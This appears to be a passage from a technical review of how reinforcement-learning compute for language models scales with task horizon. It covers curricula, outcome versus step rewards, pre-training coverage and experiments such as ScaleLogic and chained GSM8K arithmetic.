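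In this theoretical model, even a random mixture of lengths avoids exponential growth in compute. If each batch draws its length uniformly from 1 to H, about one batch in H has the length from which the model being trained can currently learn most, and the other batches change it little. Training therefore takes about H times as long as with the curriculum. In the paper's experiments, however, a uniform mixture with the same compute as the curriculum lowered accuracy on chains of two to five problems. A fivefold slowdown wouldn't lower accuracy, so the theoretical model leaves out something that matters in practice.

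### Testing the assumptions

One candidate is the assumption that each depth has its own parameters and shares only p with the others. Training on one length then can't damage the skill needed for another. In a real network, all lengths use the same parameters, so updates for one can interfere with another.

Full-length training needs exponentially more compute even without the assumption of separate parameters. The parameters behind p receive a signal from every step, but this raises their signal-to-noise ratio only by a factor of about H, to N × H × s_H. The assumption matters more for what training on short tasks can achieve. If p were the only skill, training on single problems would improve performance at every length, and long tasks would be unnecessary. With separate parameters, training on single problems can't raise success above σ_2 × ... × σ_H, which is 38% for 20 steps if every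 σ in the product is 0.95. Real models probably fall between these cases. Shared skills would reduce the compute a curriculum needs below what the theorem predicts, and interference would increase it.

The theorem also assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps. Motwani and colleagues justify this by noting that every short chain is part of a longer one. An episode at depth k earns a reward only if the first k − 1 steps are right, so training on the longer chain keeps rewarding the old skills. That argument fails when the short tasks are easier than the long ones but not part of them. For example, a model might practise small bug fixes before building a whole program, which may not involve the same fixes. If forgetting lowers the reliability of each step in a 100-step task from 99.3% to 95%, the success rate drops from 50% to 0.6%.

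Every q_j must also start above δ, which rules out a step that the model almost never gets right. A curriculum replaces a product of difficulties with something closer to a sum, which can still be large if one step is very hard. Suppose a task has ten steps with q = 0.5 and one with q = 0.000001. Full-length training produces a success about once in a billion episodes. A curriculum handles the ten ordinary steps easily but still needs about a million episodes to produce one success at the hard step.

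Finally, the curriculum needs a task and a checker at every depth. A program can create both for chained arithmetic by cutting the chain at any point and calculating the answer, but an unsolved research problem may have no useful shorter version.

### A theorem for transformers

Motwani and colleagues' model is just a list of step reliabilities, with no neural network. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network used in most language models.

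Their main example is the parity problem. The model receives d bits and must determine whether the number of ones in k secret positions is odd or even. At each step of its reasoning, it either selects a position and combines the bit there with its running result, or stops. The untrained model can already combine two bits, but it selects each position at random from about d options. It therefore follows the right path with probability about 1/d^(k+1), counting the choice to stop.

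Success isn't rare in this problem, because a wrong path still produces the right answer about half the time. The cost of outcome-only training is exponential for a different reason. Choosing the right first position helps only if the model also gets all the later choices right, so it raises the chance of a reward by a tiny amount. In the gradient, the difference between the right first choice and a wrong one is about 1/d^(k+1). Measuring a difference of size m against random noise takes about 1/m² samples, which gives the lower bound for direct training:

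samples without a curriculum ≥ about d^(2k+2)

With a curriculum, the difference at each stage is about 1/d, and there are k + 1 stages:

samples with a curriculum ≤ about (k + 1) × d²

These bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors. For d = 8 and k = 3, they are about 17 million for direct training and 256 for the curriculum. In a simulation of that case, direct training reached high accuracy after about 1.6 million samples and the curriculum after 76. Because the simulation fixes k, it confirms a large gap at one depth but doesn't test how the gap grows with depth.

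The result covers two kinds of curriculum. One stops the model's reasoning early and checks the intermediate result, then lengthens the chain. The other gives the model the beginning of a correct solution to finish, then shortens this hint. The hints require a correct solution for every training problem.

The theorem depends on a very restricted learner. Training changes only the part of the network that selects positions, and direct training gets one update while the curriculum gets one per stage. More updates probably wouldn't make direct training succeed, because the first choice has just as weak an effect until the model starts to improve. The bound holds even if direct training uses an exponentially large learning rate, so the obstacle is noise rather than the size of the gradient.

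A different algorithm could learn parity without exponential compute. Each graded answer shows whether the sum of the secret bits is odd or even, which gives a linear equation about the secret positions. With about d independent examples, a learner can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear systems. For d = 8, roughly ten examples are usually enough. Bu and colleagues note that their lower bound applies to plain gradient descent on the outcome reward, which can't combine examples in this way. The exponential compute for parity therefore comes from the update rule, even though the learner sees only the outcome.

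They also give a condition for a curriculum to help, which is that all its stages together must take less compute than learning the final task directly. If direct training takes C^L units of compute and a curriculum divides it into L stages of C units each, the total falls to L × C. With C = 100 and L = 5, that is 500 units instead of 10 billion. The condition is close to a definition, and the difficult part is showing that a real task divides so evenly. They also cite work by Ran-Milo and colleagues (2026) on finding paths through graphs. In that work, training converges quickly if the mix contains enough problems with short solutions, but training only on problems with long solutions produces exponentially small gradients.

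### Outcome rewards and step rewards

In Motwani and colleagues' model, outcome rewards are exponentially worse than step rewards for training at full length. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the two kinds of reward are nearly equivalent for learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes.

The data include only the total reward for each episode. The learner fits a function that assigns a reward to every step, so that the step rewards in each episode add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards and passes the data to any algorithm that needs them.

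This might seem bound to fail, because an overestimate at one step can cancel an underestimate at another. Episodes that share a state reveal such errors. Suppose there are two routes into a junction, A and B, and two routes out, C and D, and the totals are:

| | Leave by C | Leave by D |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive by A | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Arrive by B | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Comparing the rows shows that A is worth 0.3 more than B, and comparing the columns shows that C is worth 0.2 more than D, so the learner can choose the best route without seeing a step reward. These comparisons work because what happens after the junction doesn't depend on how the learner arrived.

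To keep the error below ε, this method needs a number of episodes of at most roughly

H³ × C × log(number of candidate reward functions) / ε²

C measures how well the data cover the learner's candidate policies. It is the largest factor by which any of those policies is more likely than the data-collecting policy to reach a particular state and take a particular action there. If C stays fixed, doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by eight.

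The proof requires only the coverage measured by C, which is much easier to achieve than coverage of whole episodes. Suppose the data-collecting policy chooses between two actions at random for 20 steps and the policy of interest always takes the first action. If the state records only the step number, C is 2, while the corresponding factor for whole episodes is 2^20, or about a million.

That advantage disappears when a language model chooses one token at a time. The state is then all the text so far, so the final state identifies the entire episode. Jia and colleagues point out that this makes the two kinds of coverage essentially the same. If good solutions are exponentially rare in the recorded data, the bound is exponential too. Step rewards don't help much then, because labels on bad solutions can't replace the missing good ones.

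In Motwani and colleagues' analysis, step rewards help because they change what the learner does next. A model that learns the first step reaches the second more often and collects better data. This can't happen with a fixed dataset, so both results can hold.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that collects its own episodes. They prove that an outcome reward is enough to find a nearly optimal policy with at most about

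C_cov × d × H³ / ε²

episodes, where d measures the complexity of the functions the learner uses to estimate rewards and values. The coverability C_cov belongs to the task. It describes how well the best possible single dataset could cover all the policies under consideration. With S states and A actions, it is at most S × A. The bound is within a factor of about H of a comparable one for step rewards.

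The algorithm behind this bound explores deliberately. It finds the most optimistic estimate of future reward that fits the data, follows the corresponding policy, and uses the result to correct the estimate. It has to estimate rewards and values together, because learning the rewards first can leave it stuck where it collects no useful data. The general version requires an optimisation that nobody knows how to do efficiently, so the bound limits the number of episodes but not the computing time.

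On a combination lock with visible mistakes, C_cov is small enough that the bound is polynomial in the horizon. Policy-gradient training on the full-length task still needs exponentially many episodes there, so the exponential growth comes from the update rule. When mistakes are hidden, C_cov can grow exponentially with the horizon, so the bound no longer rules out exponential growth in the number of episodes.

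The same paper contains a theorem that seems to contradict its main result. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks whose reward depends on d features. A learner with step rewards needs about d²/ε² episodes, while a learner with only outcome rewards needs a number exponential in d. Each step reward is easy to learn separately, but learning from only their total is as hard as finding a hidden direction in d dimensions when the reward is flat almost everywhere else.

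Both theorems hold because these tasks have poor coverability. The upper bound implies that a learner could solve them in few episodes if C_cov were small. Step rewards make up for poor coverability because they reveal a simple pattern that the learner can extend to states it hasn't visited. Summing the rewards hides this pattern. The separation grows with d while the horizon stays at two, so it isn't evidence that longer tasks need exponentially more compute.

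| Result | Learner | Outcome reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | Policy gradient at full length | Batch exponential in H | Batch linear in H |
| Jia and colleagues | Fixed dataset with coverage C | H³ × C / ε² | Same, up to powers of H |
| Chen and colleagues, upper bound | Deliberate exploration | C_cov × d × H³ / ε² | Lower by a factor of about H |
| Chen and colleagues, lower bound | Any learner, two steps, poor coverability | Exponential in d | d² / ε² |

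### What a pre-trained model buys

When a task has too many states to cover, a language model still has its pre-training. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how much this helps by comparing the pre-trained policy with the best policy that training could reach. Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the best policy makes any response more likely:

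coverage coefficient = maximum of (probability under best policy / probability under pre-trained policy)

Informally, the coefficient is the number of responses a developer has to draw from the pre-trained model before a good one appears by chance. A low coefficient therefore means good coverage.

Foster and colleagues count separately how many responses a checker has to grade and how many the learner has to sample from the model. If the best policy has a simple form based on d known features, an algorithm that seeks out informative responses can learn from about d²/ε² grades, however poor the coverage. Standard methods just sample from the current policy, and the number of grades they need can grow with the coverage coefficient.

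The sampling cost is harder to reduce. Any algorithm that works by sampling responses from the model must, in the worst case, draw at least about as many as the smaller of two numbers:

coverage coefficient, or e^(R/β)

R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model. The paper's own algorithm, SpannerSampling, nearly matches both limits. It needs few grades because it can sample many responses and send only the informative ones to the checker. The number of samples it draws is polynomial in the coverage coefficient. Grading fewer responses saves a lot of work when grading means running a long test suite, but every sampled response still takes compute.

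Suppose a task has one correct solution of H steps, and the pre-trained model takes each step correctly with probability p. Without a penalty, the best policy always produces the solution, so the coverage coefficient is 1/p^H. For 100 steps, this gives:

| Probability of each correct step | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 10^30 |
| 0.9 | 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 |

Better pre-training can therefore make a previously impossible task easy at a given length. But the coefficient still grows exponentially with length if p, the model's reliability per step, stays fixed. At p = 0.99, it reaches 23,000 at 1,000 steps. Pre-training removes this exponential growth only if p rises as tasks get longer, or if longer tasks have enough additional correct solutions.

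If R = 1 and β = 0.1, the second number is about 22,000 at any horizon, so the lower bound stops growing. But the penalty also prevents the model from moving far enough to solve long tasks. With p = 0.9, the best policy under this penalty succeeds 37% of the time at 100 steps and about once in 64,000 attempts at 200. A developer who wants success at longer horizons has to weaken the penalty, which raises the limit on the lower bound.

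A curriculum reduces the coverage the learner needs at each stage. In Bu and colleagues' tree, the coverage coefficient is about d^(k+1) for going directly from the untrained model to the final policy, but about d for going from one stage to the next. For d = 8 and k = 3, the learner takes four steps with coefficients of about 8 each instead of one step with a coefficient of about 4,096.

Foster and colleagues prove a related result for learners that explore from partial responses. With additional assumptions about the model's features, the running time depends on the coverage of individual tokens instead of whole responses. In the example with p = 0.9, the coverage coefficient for a single step is about 1.1 at any horizon. This method requires returning to a partial response, which may be impossible after an agent has sent an email or spent money.

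### Information per episode

Information theory gives a simpler estimate of the cost. Toby Ord's version of the argument, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in 2025, is that the move from pre-training to RL reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Pre-training provides a signal at every token, while outcome-based RL provides one signal after an entire episode. The Dwarkesh Podcast separates this loss into two factors:

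bits per unit of compute = episodes per unit of compute × bits per episode

Longer episodes reduce the first factor in proportion to their length, so at a constant success rate the compute needed per bit grows only linearly with episode length. A constant penalty relative to pre-training, however large, increases the compute RL needs at every length but doesn't make the growth exponential.

The second factor depends on the success rate s. A pass-or-fail result provides

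−s × log₂(s) − (1 − s) × log₂(1 − s)

bits. When success is rare, this is close to s × log₂(1/s), so it falls almost as fast as s itself. The table assumes 100 tokens per step and compares a success rate of 50% with one of 0.9^H.

| Horizon | Tokens per bit, 50% success | Tokens per bit, 0.9^H success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1,000 | 1,070 |
| 50 steps | 5,000 | 107,000 |
| 100 steps | 10,000 | 23 million |
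| 200 steps | 20,000 | 890 billion |

The exponential growth in the last column comes entirely from the falling success rate. A curriculum keeps the current task easy enough that the model can sometimes solve it, so learning each bit takes far less compute.

Counting bits gives an upper limit on what a learner can find out from its rewards, and the learner may find out much less. In the parity example with eight positions and three secrets, there are 56 combinations, so identifying the right one takes only 5.8 bits. Half of the untrained model's answers are right, so each graded answer provides about one bit. Gaussian elimination uses nearly all of this information and needs about ten examples, whereas direct gradient training took 1.6 million. Someone who considered only the information available would have predicted that parity is easy.

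### More information or a better algorithm

The theorems in favour of curricula give the curriculum learner more information than the learner it is compared with. In Bu and colleagues' proof, the curriculum learner can have its work checked at every depth, while the direct learner can have only its final answer checked. Motwani and colleagues' curriculum learner receives graded short chains that the full-length learner never sees. A sceptic could object that the exponential saving comes mostly from this extra information rather than from the curriculum itself.

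The analysis of random mixtures supports the objection. In that analysis, a learner given the same short and long tasks in random order also avoids exponential growth, so the short tasks prevent the exponential growth and the schedule only makes learning about H times faster. A better algorithm can sometimes do without the extra information from the short tasks, as Gaussian elimination does for parity, but no algorithm can do so for the all-or-nothing lock.

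Defenders of curricula can reply that the extra information is often easy to obtain. Motwani and colleagues build their long chains from existing school problems with known answers, and a program that can grade a chain of 100 problems can also grade its first 10 or 50, so the short tasks require no additional human work. The learner also needs only polynomially many graded episodes. A developer choosing how to train a model has little reason to care whether this reduction in compute counts as information or as algorithm design.

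The reply is weaker for tasks that are harder to divide into parts. Jia and colleagues show that a learner can construct step rewards from outcome checks by completing a partial solution many times and measuring how much the latest step changed the average result. They prove that rewarding this change, called the advantage, leads to the same best policy as the original reward, and that rewarding the average result itself can lead to a worse one. The method needs no human labels for individual steps, but some of the completions must succeed. If every step has a 90% chance of being right, a solution that is correct through step 90 of 100 needs about three completions on average to produce one success, while a solution that is correct through step 10 needs about 13,000.

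## Experiments that measure training cost against horizon

The theorems give different growth rates because they assume different learners and rewards, so we need measurements to see which assumptions fit real training. Wang and colleagues made the most detailed measurements so far. They wrote ScaleLogic, a program that generates logic puzzles of a chosen depth, then trained a separate model for each depth and recorded how much RL each needed. The amount followed a power law in depth for all five logics they tried.

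### Puzzles of controlled depth

Each puzzle lists facts and rules about a person, then four candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows from the facts and rules. A fact might be that Alice is "abcde", and a rule might be that if Alice is "abcde", then Alice is "bcdef". The attributes are random five-letter strings, so the model can't use what it knows about the world.

The program builds each proof backwards from its conclusion. It generates a rule that would prove the conclusion, then support for that rule's premises, and continues until the proof is D levels deep. After building four such proofs, it breaks three of them by removing or altering one randomly chosen fact or rule in each. It also adds as many as five irrelevant rules and shuffles the facts and rules. The model therefore has to follow four proofs of similar length to find the complete one. The researchers checked 1,000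 puzzles from every configuration with a theorem prover, and every label was correct.

ScaleLogic limits the number of rules in a puzzle to about four times the maximum depth, or roughly one per level for each of the four proofs, so that proofs don't double in size with each level. A puzzle twice as deep is thus only about twice as long, and a conventional program can solve it in time proportional to the size of the proof. The experiment therefore measures how efficiently RL learns a task that has an efficient solution. It can't show what happens when the task itself is exponentially hard.

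The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards any group of attempts that all received the same reward. Each RL step used 256 puzzles with eight attempts at each, and the reward depended only on the final answer. To train for depth D, they spread the puzzles evenly over depths 1 to D. They measured how much training each depth required by counting the RL steps until the model correctly answered 90% of new puzzles from the same mix.

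This threshold is less strict than requiring 90% accuracy at depth D. On a mix of depths 1 to 24, a model that solved everything up to depth 21 and guessed on the rest would score about 91%. The exponent stays the same if the depth the model has mastered is a fixed fraction of D, but mastering depth D itself takes more steps than the reported counts.

### The exponents

The five logics are ordered so that each adds one kind of rule to the one before. The table gives the scaling exponent γ for the amount of training, measured both in RL steps and in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which also depend on how much text the model reads and writes.

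| Logic | Depths | γ in steps | γ in FLOPs | FLOPs when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules only | 16 to 96 | 1.05 | 1.44 | × 2.7 |
| Adds "and" | 6 to 28 | 1.67 | 2.26 | × 4.8 |
| Adds "not" | 6 to 28 | 1.77 | 2.26 | × 4.8 |
| Adds "or" | 6 to 20 | 2.11 | 2.62 | × 6.1 |
| Adds "for all" | 4 to 14 | 2.60 | 3.12 | × 8.7 |

Each extra level added a nearly constant number of RL steps when the puzzles used only if-then rules, but with quantifiers ("for all"), each level took more steps than the last. The exponents are higher when measured in FLOPs instead of steps, because deeper puzzles have longer prompts and the models also learned to write longer answers.

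Prompt length doesn't explain the differences between logics, even though richer logics make prompts longer at a given depth. Training took 80 steps to reach depth 96 with if-then rules, on prompts of about 3,000 tokens, but 98 steps to reach depth 8 with quantifiers, on prompts of only 744 tokens. Wang and colleagues also rewrote the if-then rules with meaningless additions such as "and True" and "or False". The exponent stayed near 1, so the extra words alone don't make training harder.

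The pattern held for two other models. Qwen3-8B, which is twice as large as Qwen3-4B, had exponents from 0.99 to 2.53, slightly lower than the smaller model's in every logic. Ministral3-3B, from a different developer, had exponents of 0.87 for if-then rules, 1.37 with "and" and 1.39 with "not". Lowering the accuracy threshold to 85% changed Qwen3-4B's exponents only slightly, to between 1.10 and 2.73.

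The model also learned more from the logics that needed more compute to train on. Its average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 49.4% to 60.1% after training with quantifiers to depth 14, but only to about 52% with if-then rules, even at depth 96. A low exponent may therefore mean that the deeper tasks contain little new to learn.

### Testing the power law against an exponential

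Wang and colleagues fitted two curves to the step counts for each logic, a power law and an exponential:

steps = a × D^γ or steps = a × e^(bD)

They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the difference in AIC depends only on how closely they fit. The power law fit better in every logic, by 13.9 to 23.4 points. A difference of 13.9 means the data are about 1,000 times as likely under the better curve, given the usual assumptions about random errors.

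For quantifiers, the fitted exponential overestimates the growth in the number of steps. The number rose from 98 at depth 8 to 414 at depth 14, a factor of 4.2. The fitted power law predicts a factor of 4.3, and the exponential predicts 6.7.

The two curves diverge soon after the depths in the experiment. From depth 14 to depth 56, the number of steps grows by a factor of 37 under the power law for quantifiers and about 630,000 under the exponential. Wang and colleagues therefore call the power law a description of the range they observed and don't claim that it continues indefinitely.

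A harder test is to fit both curves to shallow puzzles and predict the deeper ones. For the logic with "and", the step counts at depths 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 were 9, 14, 20, 24 and 32. Fitted to those five points, the power law predicts about 70 steps at depth 24 and the exponential predicts about 156. The actual count was 95, which is closer to the power law.

The power law's prediction may be too low because the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps, which probably achieve about as much as five ordinary ones. Subtracting five steps from every count before fitting, then adding them back afterwards, gives a prediction of 98 steps at depth 24 for the power law and about 300 for the exponential. This rough correction favours the power law much more clearly, but it also raises the exponent for the shallow puzzles from 1.5 to about 2.2. The shape of the curve is therefore better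 established than the exact exponent, at least in this logic.

### Mixes of depths and RL algorithms

The main experiment used a uniform mix of depths. For the logic with "and", Wang and colleagues also tried a curriculum and training on the hardest depth alone, with three runs at each depth. The curriculum began with depths 1 to 8, which the untrained model could already mostly solve, and added four more depths whenever recent accuracy reached 70%.

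| Training puzzles | γ in steps | Steps when depth doubles | Steps when depth rises from 8 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | 1.33 | × 2.5 | × 5.3 |
| Uniform over depths 1 to D | 1.70 | × 3.2 | × 8.4 |
| Depth D only | 2.36 | × 5.1 | × 19 |

The ranking agrees with the theory of Motwani and colleagues, but the differences are smaller than the theory predicts. In their analysis, a uniform mix takes about H times as long as a curriculum, which would raise the exponent by 1. Here it rose by only 0.37. With quantifiers, a curriculum reduced the exponent by 0.30, from 2.60 to 2.30.

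The curriculum may have helped by shortening the delay before models started writing much longer chains of reasoning. In the training records, models usually began to improve at that point. Under the curriculum, this happened after a similar number of steps at every target depth. With the uniform mix, it happened later for deeper targets, with an especially long delay between depths 20 and 24. Training on the hardest depth alone produced even longer delays, during which answers stayed short and accuracy barely changed. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether longer reasoning caused the improvement.

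The choice of RL algorithm mattered less than the mix of depths. On the uniform mix, the exponent was 2.05 for plain GRPO, 1.70 for DAPO and 1.65 for GSPO, which updates at the level of whole answers. Part of DAPO's advantage over GRPO may come from how steps are counted, because a DAPO step doesn't include the attempts that DAPO generates and then discards.

Qwen3-4B scored 97% on puzzles with quantifiers up to depth 8 after supervised training on correct proofs, compared with 90% after RL with the same number of training sequences. But supervised training lowered its average on the eight benchmarks from 49% to 24%, while RL raised it to 56%.

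Training also improved performance beyond the trained depth, up to a limit. A model trained with quantifiers to depth 14 still scored 40% at depth 28. Of six much larger models tested without this training, only Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did as well. But this model and one trained to depth 12 fell to chance at about three times their trained depths, even when allowed answers four times as long. The trained models had learned to search further without learning a procedure that works at any depth.

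### Why hardest-only training didn't become exponential

Motwani and colleagues' theory predicts that training only at full length needs a batch that grows exponentially with the horizon. Wang and colleagues kept the batch fixed and found a power law with an exponent of 2.36. Several features of the experiment could explain the difference, but nobody has yet separated their effects.

The evidence for a power law is also weaker here than in the main experiment. The researchers report an AIC comparison for the five logics trained on uniform mixes but not for the hardest-only runs, which varied most from one run to the next.

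Guessing is an obvious explanation. A random guess is right 25% of the time, so about 90% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a puzzle where the right action was rare. A run had a 50% chance of learning the action once the expected number of groups containing a success reached about 35. ScaleLogic passes that number in its first batch. A free-form task with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 groups to reach it, or 17 batches of the same size.

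But a lucky guess reveals nothing about how to find a proof, so it isn't a rare right action. In the simple signal-to-noise model, guessing makes learning harder. Suppose the model being trained completes a valid proof with a small probability q and otherwise guesses. Without answer choices, failed attempts barely affect the update, and the batch has to grow in proportion to 1/q. With four choices, the update rewards lucky guesses and penalises unlucky ones whatever the reasoning was, so every attempt adds noise and the batch has to grow in proportion to 1/q². For q = 1/1,000, that is roughly a million attempts instead of a thousand. If q fell exponentially with depth, the batch would still have to grow exponentially, despite the 25% success rate from guessing.

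Multiple choice could still help by rewarding partial skill. A model that can follow only part of each proof will sometimes find the break in a false one, rule out that candidate and guess among the rest. Since each break is at a random place, a model that can check a fraction f of each proof finds any given break with probability f. With three false candidates, its expected accuracy is

(1 + f + f² + f³) / 4

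This gives an accuracy of 25% for f = 0, 47% for f = 0.5 and 86% for f = 0.9. Learning to check one more level raises f by about 1/D, so accuracy rises by at least 1/(4D), or 2.5 percentage points at depth 10 and 0.25 points at depth 100. Detecting a difference ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many attempts, so the number of attempts needed for each improvement grows as D² instead of exponentially.

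This calculation is an inference from how the puzzles are built, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it. They varied the number of candidates only at depth 8 with quantifiers, where the number of steps grew as the number of candidates to the power 1.41. Extra candidates make a guess less likely to be right but also add proofs to check, and this result doesn't separate the two effects.

Other tests do rule out that the model learned only to guess better. On the same puzzles, its score stayed close to the original 34% when the researchers gave rewards at random or only for the format of the answer. When they checked the reasoning behind 1,768 correct answers from the trained model, 94.6% of the intermediate claims were true, and in 89.4% of cases the earlier claims were enough to prove the answer. These results come from a uniform mix, so they don't directly explain the hardest-only runs.

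The untrained model's existing skill probably matters too. In the logic with "and", Qwen3-4B could already solve most puzzles shallower than depth 8, and the deepest runs went only to 28. If it completed a proof of depth 8 in 80% of attempts and was equally reliable at every level, it would complete a proof of depth 28 in 46% of attempts. The expected number of attempts per complete proof would rise only from 1.25 to 2.2, and other sources of growth could easily hide an exponential this weak. The researchers left out depths where the untrained model scored 85% or more, since there was little left to learn, and they included none where it had almost no chance of making progress.

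The logic with quantifiers would be a tougher test of hardest-only training, because the untrained model scored only 34% on its puzzles of depths 1 to 8, not far above chance. But Wang and colleagues tried hardest-only training only in the logic with "and".

Finally, every level of a ScaleLogic proof requires nearly the same operation, so a model that learns to write out its search carefully may become more reliable at all levels at once. In Motwani and colleagues' theory, by contrast, each later step can require an additional skill, which makes full-length training harder. The sudden improvements when answers lengthened are consistent with a shared skill but don't prove that there is one.

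Fu and colleagues found exponential growth on tasks without answer choices or partial credit. In one task, the model receives n arithmetic puzzles, each requiring it to combine four numbers to reach a target, and it earns the outcome reward only if it solves all n. In another, it applies a series of operations to a matrix and must get each one right before moving on to the next. Their theorem gives a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to p^(n/2) for such tasks, so the number of attempts needed grows as 1/p^n.

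The difference in rewards is the most plausible reason the two teams found different growth, but their tasks also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would use ScaleLogic puzzles that require a written proof instead of a choice, and reward only complete proofs. If the compute needed to train on only the hardest puzzles then grew exponentially with horizon, the reward would explain most of the difference. If it still followed a power law, shared skills or the model's starting ability would be better explanations.

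### A longer horizon without a longer task

An older experiment isolated one source of cost. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained small image networks from scratch to label handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The network saw one random digit at a time and immediately received a reward of 1 for a correct label or 0 for a wrong one. Its answer did not affect which digit came next.

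The researchers lengthened the horizon by changing how the learner assigned credit. At a horizon of h = 1, each label got credit only for its own reward. At longer horizons, it also got credit for later rewards, discounted by a factor of 1 − 2/(h + 1) for each further digit. At h = 256, a label's credit included the results for hundreds of later digits that it couldn't have influenced. These results added noise, and the learner needed more examples to average it out.

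Their analysis gives the noise in the update as approximately

noise variance = A + B × (h + 1/h − 2)

A is the noise in the task itself and B measures the noise from misplaced credit. The B term is zero at h = 1 and nearly proportional to h at long horizons, rising from about 98B at h = 100 to 198B at h = 200. Doubling the variance doubles the number of examples needed, so that number should be a constant plus an amount proportional to h.

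The measurements broadly agreed. For networks of ten sizes, the number of digits needed to reach 99% accuracy grew linearly with h, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At very short horizons, the number fell as h increased, which the researchers attribute to poorly tuned training settings.

Hilton and colleagues summarise this by saying that horizon mostly changes the coefficient of their scaling law, not its exponent. The exponent describes how the best network size grows with the compute budget, so it differs from the γ of Wang and colleagues. A longer horizon increased the compute needed to train a network of a given size properly, but had little effect on how the best size scaled with compute. The fitted exponent did fall from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256, though the researchers think insufficient training of the larger networks caused at least part of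 the drop.

For a network of fixed size, the result corresponds to γ = 1 once h is large, so doubling the horizon eventually doubles the compute. This applies only to the compute needed to account for more distant rewards. The learner never has to complete a chain of correct steps, and a reward is always available, so successes can't become exponentially rare. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out exploration and curricula. In a task that needs either, the linear growth accounts for only part of the compute.

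### Tools, longer outputs and larger models

Later work on RL scaling has mostly varied compute and model size. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, fitted curves for two games without varying the horizon, and successfully predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. In one game, Craftax, the best model size sometimes fell as compute increased, although the overall trend was upward, and they argue that scaling laws needn't exist for every RL environment. The main curves of Wang and colleagues rest on a single run at each depth, so random variation could hide a similar irregularity.

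For agents that use tools, the available experiments compare a few episode lengths without fitting a cost curve. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained agents on simulated websites with limits of 5, 10 and 20 actions per attempt. The agent with a limit of 5 learned fastest but then got worse with more training. The agent with a limit of 20 learned slowly at first but later did better on sites that required exploration. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. A limit of 50 turns helped on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving several apps, but made training unstable on BFCL, a test of calling software functions.

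Both experiments changed how long the agent was allowed to work on the same tasks. A higher limit can make a task easier by letting the agent recover from mistakes, but it also makes learning noisier. The results therefore show that long episodes can slow training, but they don't give a value of γ for tasks that need more steps.

Agents also produce much longer outputs than the ScaleLogic models, whose answers were limited to 8,192 tokens during training. Wang and colleagues estimated FLOPs as proportional to the number of tokens. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) points out that the work of attending to earlier text, done for each new token, grows with the length of that text, so the compute to generate a very long attempt grows with the square of its length. If the number of RL steps grows as D^1.67 and the length of each attempt grows in proportion to D, total compute grows as D^2.67 for short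 attempts and approaches D^3.67 when attention to earlier text dominates. The extra work of attention didn't noticeably affect the ScaleLogic results, where exponents measured in hours of computer time were close to those measured in FLOPs.

A power law also appears in comparisons between complete models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites an analysis by Whitfill and colleagues (2025) in which METR's time horizon rises as a power of training compute, though they estimated some horizons from other benchmark scores. Models trained with more compute usually have better data and methods too, and their compute includes pre-training. The relationship therefore doesn't show how much more RL the same model would need to learn tasks twice as long.

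## Experiments that change how models are trained on long tasks

Wang and colleagues measured how much compute training took over a range of task lengths. Experiments more commonly compare several ways of training on the same long tasks. Researchers change one part of the training, such as the mix of task lengths, the size of an action or the source of feedback, and measure how much the results improve.

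### A curriculum on chained arithmetic

Motwani and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, an open model with about three billion parameters. They gave it their chains of school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset and rewarded only a correct final answer.

In the curriculum, the model trained for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on pairs, and so on up to chains of five, with 200 examples at each length. Three comparison models used the same compute. One trained only on single problems, one only on chains of five, and one on an even mix of all five lengths. The table shows their accuracy on new problems.

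| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 82.79% | 35.06% | 20.07% | 6.70% | 3.57% |
| Single problems only | 86.80% | 37.14% | 21.43% | 6.70% | 3.87% |
| Even mix of lengths | 82.80% | 12.66% | 2.04% | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| Chains of five only | 82.71% | 43.36% | 20.41% | 3.22% | 1.49% |
| Curriculum up to five | 85.97% | 58.51% | 36.39% | 18.77% | 9.82% |

The percentages for chains of five are consistent with a test of 336 chains, which would mean the curriculum raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 33. Most of this improvement came before the model had trained on any chains of five. Accuracy on them was 6.25% after the stage on pairs and 9.23% after the stage on chains of four, so the last stage added about two correct answers.

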